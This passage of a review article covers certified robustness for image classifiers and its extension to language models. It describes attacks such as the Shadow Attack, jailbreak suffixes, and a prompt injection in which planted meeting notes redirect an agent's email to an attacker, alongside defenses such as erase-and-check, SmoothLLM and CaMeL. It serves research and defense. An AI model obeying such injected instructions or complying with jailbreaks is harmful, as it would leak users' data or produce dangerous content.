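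The methods descended from Wong and Kolter's and Gowal's are still used at a small scale. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) used a seven-layer network in its experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

### Why progress has been slow

Most convex relaxations replace each ReLU separately with a larger convex region, such as Wong and Kolter's triangle, which limits how tight their bounds can be. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues showed that many published methods approximate the same problem, which is to find the best bound obtainable by relaxing each ReLU separately. They then solved that problem exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between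 the robustness that faster methods could prove and the robustness measured by attacks, so most of the looseness came from relaxing the ReLUs separately.

Later verifiers overcame this barrier by considering several ReLUs together or splitting the problem into cases, but this takes time. Mangal, Leino and colleagues noted in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) that leading verifiers could need five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases on a small adversarially trained network.

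Smoothing adds computation every time someone uses the classifier. Carlini and colleagues could process 825 noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images a second on a high-end graphics processor. At 100,000 copies per image, one certificate takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images takes about two weeks. Using fewer copies is faster but shrinks the certified radius. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, the largest possible radius falls from 3.8σ with 100,000 copies to 3.2σ with 10,000 and 1.5σ with 100.

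Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, tried to reduce this computation by weakening the guarantee. They replaced most of the sampling with a faster check, tuned so that, on average, an attack would change the answer and still get approval on at most 5% of future inputs. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, full smoothing approved 70% of images using 2,000 passes per image, while the faster check approved 56% using 51. This method bounds the average failure rate but no longer gives a guarantee for any particular image.

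The third drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used on ImageNet is 88.6% accurate without smoothing. Smoothing reduced this to 82.8% in their setting for radius 0.5 and to 60.0% in their setting for radius 3. Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss is not inevitable. In standard datasets, images of different classes lie further apart than twice the usual radius, so some function must exist that is both fully accurate and robust on them. A simple Lipschitz calculation could even certify the robustness of one such function exactly. But they grant that such a function may be hard to learn and would need a larger network than robustness alone requires. LipNeXt's results partly support their argument, since its accuracy and its certificates on ImageNet both improved with size.

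### An ℓ2 certificate gives little protection in ℓ∞

The input's dimension d, the number of values in an image, imposes a separate limit. If an attacker changes each value by r, the whole change has an ℓ2 length of r × √d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers all ℓ∞ attacks only up to size R/√d.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/388, about 0.33/255, or a third of one brightness level. Digital images usually store whole levels, so the 71% result does not rule out an attack that changes every value by the smallest possible step. To guarantee 8/255 this way, the ℓ2 radius would have to be 8/255 × 388, or about 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from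 black to white.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues showed in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that other kinds of noise do not solve this problem for ℓ∞ in high dimensions, although Cohen and colleagues had hoped they might. They proved that, for a large class of methods that add independent noise to every value, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Doubling a photograph's width and height therefore halves this radius. Gaussian noise already does about as well as this limit allows, so a certificate that avoids the limit must use more information about the network than its votes on noisy copies.

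### Wrong answers with valid certificates

An attacker can try to produce a wrong answer that has a valid certificate. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this with the Shadow Attack in *Breaking certified defenses*. They dropped the limit on the size of the change and instead penalised roughness, large shifts in overall colour, and differences between the red, green and blue channels. The resulting changes look like soft variations in lighting and can be far larger than the certified radius.

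One attack on a smoothed classifier adjusted an image until hundreds of noisy copies of it tended to receive the same wrong label, which also gave the image a large certificate. The classifier labeled one altered photograph of a black swan as a hook, with a strong certificate. The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every tested image for which the classifier had given an answer.

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certified radii on average than natural ones at all four noise levels. At σ = 0.5, for example, the average radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet, the averages were nearly equal at the lowest noise level, but at σ = 0.5 the natural images had the larger average, 0.61 compared with 0.38 for attacked images. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger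 radii.

These certificates were all correct. The original photograph lay outside the certified ball around the attacked one, so the proof did not apply to it. But anyone who took a large radius as a sign that the label was right would have been misled.

Gilmer and colleagues had already raised a broader objection to norm balls in 2018, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Real attackers seldom need to make invisible changes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. The usual threat model is too weak because it excludes such attacks, but it also gives attackers too much power by letting them set every pixel exactly, which few people outside a laboratory can do.

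### Do certificates provide security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argued in *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) that certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and an attacked image can have one just as a clean image can. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label with the same confidence, which would certify every input but be useless. An attacker can also get around a certificate by switching to another norm or rotating the image. People who hear the word "guaranteed" may drop other precautions.

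They also argued that certificates can help attackers. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had used certified radii to skip regions that contained no adversarial examples, and found smaller adversarial perturbations more often than comparable attacks did. This is a reason not to publish certificates, though withholding them helps less against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, who could calculate them anyway.

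Mangal and colleagues had answered doubts of this kind two years earlier. They regard resistance within a norm ball as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They would not replace the ball with a more human notion of similarity, because nobody can define one formally. A second neural network could judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Methods developed for norm balls also apply to some other attacks. For instance, a researcher can describe a rotation by its angle and certify a range of angles.

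They also claim that certification ends the contest between attackers and defenders within the certified radius. Wong and Kolter had shown that no change within that radius can fool a system that answers only when it has a certificate.

This argument is sound, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the classifier's answer cannot change if the attacker stays within the bound. The Shadow Attack worked because its changes exceeded that bound. The two groups disagree about whether someone deploying a classifier can know how large an attacker's changes will be, and someone using one with a camera on a public road cannot be sure of this.

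Robustness inside the norm ball is a minimum requirement for security wherever the attacker controls the pixels, for example by uploading a file. Such an attacker can make every change the ball allows and more, so a network that fails inside it is insecure. The argument is weaker when the attacker can only put stickers on an object, because many of the changes in the ball are then impossible. A network can also meet the requirement without a proof. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, adversarial training may well meet it on more images than any certified network does, but with a certified network nobody has to wait for better attacks to find out. On full-size photographs, smoothing certificates fall far short of the 8/255 ℓ∞ limit.

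### Practical use

In 2023 Mangal and colleagues wrote that companies were deploying models despite adversarial examples and that certified defenses were "not widely adopted". Two years later Cullen and colleagues said that certification research had remained at "low levels of technology readiness". They blamed this partly on the research. Papers rarely compare how much computation different kinds of certificate need, and an annual competition for verifiers leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks, so a potential user has little basis for choosing.

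Some researchers are working on the practical obstacles. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tested a faster form of smoothing on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer, though still with CIFAR-10 images. Others have used Lipschitz-bounded networks to label every pixel in medical images.

Aviation has taken a more formal interest. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a study of how mathematical proofs could support the approval of machine learning in aircraft. Proofs may be better suited to systems like the collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex analysed than to image classifiers. Each of those networks has only five inputs, including the distance between two aircraft and their speeds. An engineer can state a requirement for a whole range of distances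 and speeds, and a verifier can check the entire range rather than only a small ball around each test example.

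## Why did safety research turn to red-teaming language models, and can certificates follow?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers who studied attacks on image classifiers turned to large language models, which write text in reply to a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Researchers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to test it. Like the attacks on image classifiers, red-teaming can find failures but cannot prove that none remain.

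### What declined

None of the available paper counts separates certified defenses from other work. Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda University (2026) continued the list with a program trained to recognise similar papers, which had found 2,806 more by 1 September 2026. In less than a year, the field produced about a fifth as many papers as were on the original list. But the new entries include papers on jailbreaks, poisoned training data and attacks on software agents, so we can learn little from the total about research on image classifiers.

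At least four of the 226 papers listed for August 2026 have "certified" or "certifiable" in their titles, and these four concern language models or systems built on them. Work on older kinds of certificate also continues. The annual contest for verifiers reached its seventh edition with *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defenses among those cited by 16 surveys of AI security. The yearly counts of both fall after 2022, but Zhang thinks this is probably because surveys lag behind new work. Nobody has shown that the number of papers on certified robustness fell.

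The evidence that certified defenses lost some of their share of attention is better but indirect, because it shows funders changing emphasis and includes no figure for certified work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception in 2019. Its 2025 program, SABER, aims to build a red team for military AI. Open Philanthropy, which had earlier funded academic work on adversarial robustness, included jailbreaks among the topics in its 2025 call for safety research.

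Several leading researchers in certified robustness also began to study language-model jailbreaks. Zico Kolter, who had helped develop both the convex relaxation and the tight smoothing theorem, and Matt Fredrikson, who had worked on Lipschitz-bounded networks, co-wrote an influential paper on automated jailbreaks in 2023. Eric Wong, Kolter's co-author on the convex relaxation, helped design a jailbreak defense the same year. But Fredrikson also co-wrote LipNeXt in 2026, so researchers could work on language models without giving up certificates.

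Certified defenses were still far from deployment, according to Cullen and colleagues, so researchers gave up little practical use when they turned to red-teaming language models. They turned because chatbots had become the systems people worried about most, and a certificate for small changes to pixels does not apply to chatbots.

### Doubts before ChatGPT

Some of the dissatisfaction was older. In 2022 Carlini, then at Google, gave a talk called *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, in which he compared the rapid progress of image generators with the slow progress of defenses. He also compared the field with cryptography, where the encryption standard AES was "basically perfect" within six years. After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defenses that "are broken by undergrads". He wrote in his slides that a diffusion-model result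 would come out in about a day. If this was the denoising paper of June 2022, he gave the talk about five months before ChatGPT appeared.

Carlini named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that had surprised him most, and he did not count certificates among the failures. He objected to the problem itself, asking, "Who even is the adversary here?" He wanted more attacks and defenses on practical systems. Researchers soon had such systems in chatbots, which had millions of users, some of whom were already trying to break them.

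Zhang adds that researchers have a stronger incentive to attack models than to defend them, because every new model is a new target and one failure is enough for an attack paper, while a defense has to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. This would favour red-teaming even if proofs were just as valuable. Paper counts support this explanation only in part. Attack papers outnumbered defense papers by about two to one at security conferences, but defense papers were slightly ahead at ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the smoothing theorem.

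### No definition of harm and no limit on prompts

The main obstacle is that language models have much less that can be certified. A certificate needs a set of inputs and a property that holds for all of them. For image classifiers, these are the norm ball and an unchanged label. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that jailbreaks have no good equivalent of either.

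Harmful output has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful, but these judges are less reliable than people, and attackers can fool them too. Even people struggle, since someone without expertise cannot easily tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

Any prompt counts as a fair attack on a language model because developers want the model never to give out certain content, whatever the prompt. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image, so if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", it has made no mistake. Researchers therefore limit attacks on classifiers to small edits that don't change the correct answer. If a language model's weights are public, an attacker can also retrain it.

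Attacks also give weaker evidence about language models than about image classifiers. A program can attack an image classifier by following the network's gradients towards a bad input, and such programs find worse cases than people do. Gradients are harder to use on text because text is discrete, and nobody has a formula for harm that a program could maximise. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better jailbreaks than automated methods, and they see "little hope" of building defenses on principled foundations. The worst case therefore has no proven upper bound, and its lower bound comes from a patchy search.

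Rando and colleagues also set out opposing views. One is that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones. On this view, norm balls were always a simplification, and researchers could have invented similar limits for prompts but chose to face real attackers. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs and need not label everything correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. A third view is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones.

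They propose keeping two kinds of research apart. Papers about real-world security can demonstrate attacks on loosely defined problems when the danger is clear. Papers that aim at scientific understanding should choose formally defined subproblems, as norm balls once were. The possible toy problems they mention include jailbreaks that add only a limited amount of text. Other researchers had already produced certificates for a version of that problem in 2023.

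### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who adds a string of text to the end of a harmful request. The string can be obvious gibberish, since the attacker doesn't need to hide it from a person. The defense assumes that the attacker adds at most d tokens, which are the words or parts of words that language models read.

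The defense, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that classifies prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then erases up to d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each erasure. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

The proof is that if the attacker added five tokens, the copy with five tokens removed is the original request. If the filter would have flagged that request on its own, the system also rejects the attacked version, whatever the five tokens were. With d = 20, the defense needs 21 checks, while the 32,000-token vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token additions.

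The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on ordinary harmful prompts, so measuring it doesn't require running an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful prompts. At d = 20, the system also passed 97% of safe prompts. A smaller model they trained for the task caught all 120 harmful test prompts, though its training prompts came from the same collection. Without such a defense, an added string of 20 tokens could reduce GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%.

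The method needs more computation against stronger attackers. If the attacker can insert one block of text anywhere in the prompt, the number of checks grows with the prompt's length multiplied by d. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, the defense must try every combination of tokens to remove. With the smaller filter, this took 0.32 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six. More checks also give the filter more chances to reject a safe prompt by mistake.

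The guarantee does not cover attacks that reword the request. Erasing tokens cannot recover the original wording, so the defence works only if the filter recognises the new wording. The filter also determines what counts as harmful. The proof shows that added tokens cannot hide a request the filter would otherwise have caught, but it does not correct the filter's mistakes.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

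*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. The defense makes several copies of a prompt, changes a random selection of the characters in each, and gives every copy to the language model. An automatic classifier labels each response as harmful or harmless. If most are harmless, the system returns one of the harmless ones.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, but SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the text an attacker adds stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. Given that assumption, the guarantee follows from a probability calculation. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 are the attack, and the defense changes 24 characters at random in each copy of the prompt. On average, ten of the changes fall within the attack. If k is 8, the attack fails on 86% of copies, and a vote among ten copies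 stops it more than 99.9% of the time.

Robey and colleagues called this a simplifying assumption and had some evidence for it. On two models, changing a tenth of the characters in automatically generated attack strings could reduce their success rate to below 1%. But those strings were gibberish that stopped working when slightly altered, while a manipulative request in ordinary English can still work with a few typos.

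Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the same two models and concluded that it "rarely holds in practice". Attack success rates fell gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero. In one experiment on Llama 2, the fitted curve levelled off at about 4%. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with at least k changed characters still succeeds with probability at most ε. In their worked example, where k is 6 and ε is 5%, ten copies are enough for a 95% chance of stopping the attack.

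The new assumption fits the data better, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra took the values of k and ε from attacks they already had. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defense's random changes. A new, sturdier attack can exceed ε, and then the calculated 95% no longer applies. The first certified defenses were supposed to remove this dependence on known attacks.

### Hiding tokens at random

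*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a defense that avoids assumptions about the attack, but its mathematics contains an error. The defense hides a random selection of the user's tokens, asks the model whether to refuse, and repeats this many times to take a vote. A sample that hides every token the attacker altered is the same as it would have been without the attack.

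Let ρ be the probability that a sample hides all the altered tokens. In the worst case the attacker controls every other sample. The leading answer's share of the votes can then fall by 1 − ρ, and its rival's can rise by the same amount. The answer is safe if

leading share − rival share > 2(1 − ρ)

Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem has 1 − 2ρ on the right-hand side, which is smaller by exactly 1 and makes the condition much easier to satisfy. In their recommended setting, each sample keeps 70% of the tokens, so a single altered token appears in 70% of the samples and could control their votes. The proof then requires a lead of more than 1.4, although no lead can exceed 1.

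| Tokens kept | Chance that a sample hides one altered token | Most altered tokens the proof can certify | Average reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 18.4 |
| 30% | 70% | 1 | 22.5 |

Even if the theorem were correct, it would not explain the reported averages. With 100,000 samples that all agree, it could certify at most seven altered tokens in the 70% setting. The text and the tables also give different figures for the method's certified accuracy, 94.1% and 89.4%. The proof only covers attackers who replace tokens, while many jailbreaks add them. The certificates are therefore not valid as published, but the defense may still work against known attacks. Cheng and colleagues report that it cut one attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%.

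A correct version is possible if the model sees far fewer tokens. If samples keep only 10% of the tokens, the proof can cover up to six altered tokens. But the model's score on a general-knowledge test then fell to 34.2%, from about 68% when samples kept most of the tokens.

Guarantees also weaken over long conversations. If a certificate guarantees only that each reply is safe with probability 0.9, whatever came before it, the guarantee for 20 replies is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) divides conversations into types of exchange and bounds the risk within each type and in moving between them, which roughly doubled the guaranteed probability. Six language models did better in tests than their certified minimum, which is consistent with the bound but cannot confirm it.

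### How developers test models now

Most jailbreak defenses offer no proof of robustness. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts them by where they act. Some screen the prompt, add safety instructions or retrain the model, and others intervene while the model writes or check its finished response. Developers often combine several of these defenses. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that can include red-teaming results such as the share of attacks that succeeded.

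Like empirical robust accuracy, an attack success rate depends on the attacks tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger attacks, adapted to the specific defense, could get past defenses against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Xu and colleagues add that a single success rate does not show whether an attack works consistently or transfers to other models.

Outsiders also find it hard to check developers' results. Rando and colleagues note that companies update their models without announcing it and keep parts of their defenses secret. These practices can protect users by making attacks harder to develop, but they prevent other researchers from repeating a test on the same system. A company may accept this if it only needs to make failures rare, but for the most dangerous requests, a single successful attack could be serious.

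### Guarantees in the software around a model

Some attacks aim for an outcome that ordinary software can check for. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads while working for somebody else, such as an email or web page. If the instructions tell the model to send private files to a stranger, software can check whether a file is about to go to an unapproved address, whereas "harmful text" has no formal definition to check against.

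CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, uses this difference. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who both co-wrote the pessimistic 2026 paper, helped design it. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts information from it, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

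Suppose a user asks for a report to be sent to the person named in some meeting notes, and an attacker has put a false address in the notes. The second model may well return the attacker's address. The software still has a record that the address came from the notes, so it can block the email or ask the user to approve it. This protection does not require either model to resist manipulation.

In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, with these guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That 7-point drop is much smaller than the loss of accuracy in image classifiers certified at ℓ∞ 8/255, though the two kinds of guarantee cover very different things.

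CaMeL does not make the models' text reliable. If an email contains lies, a summary of it may repeat them, and rules about where data can go cannot prevent that. Its design also assumes a trusted user, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks. Somebody has to write the rules, and a rule that allows too much leaves a gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a weakness in the choice of Python, whose flexible data types and error handling make programs hard to analyse in advance and "prevent strong guarantees about information flow". For example, an attacker might learn something about private data from whether a program stops with an error.
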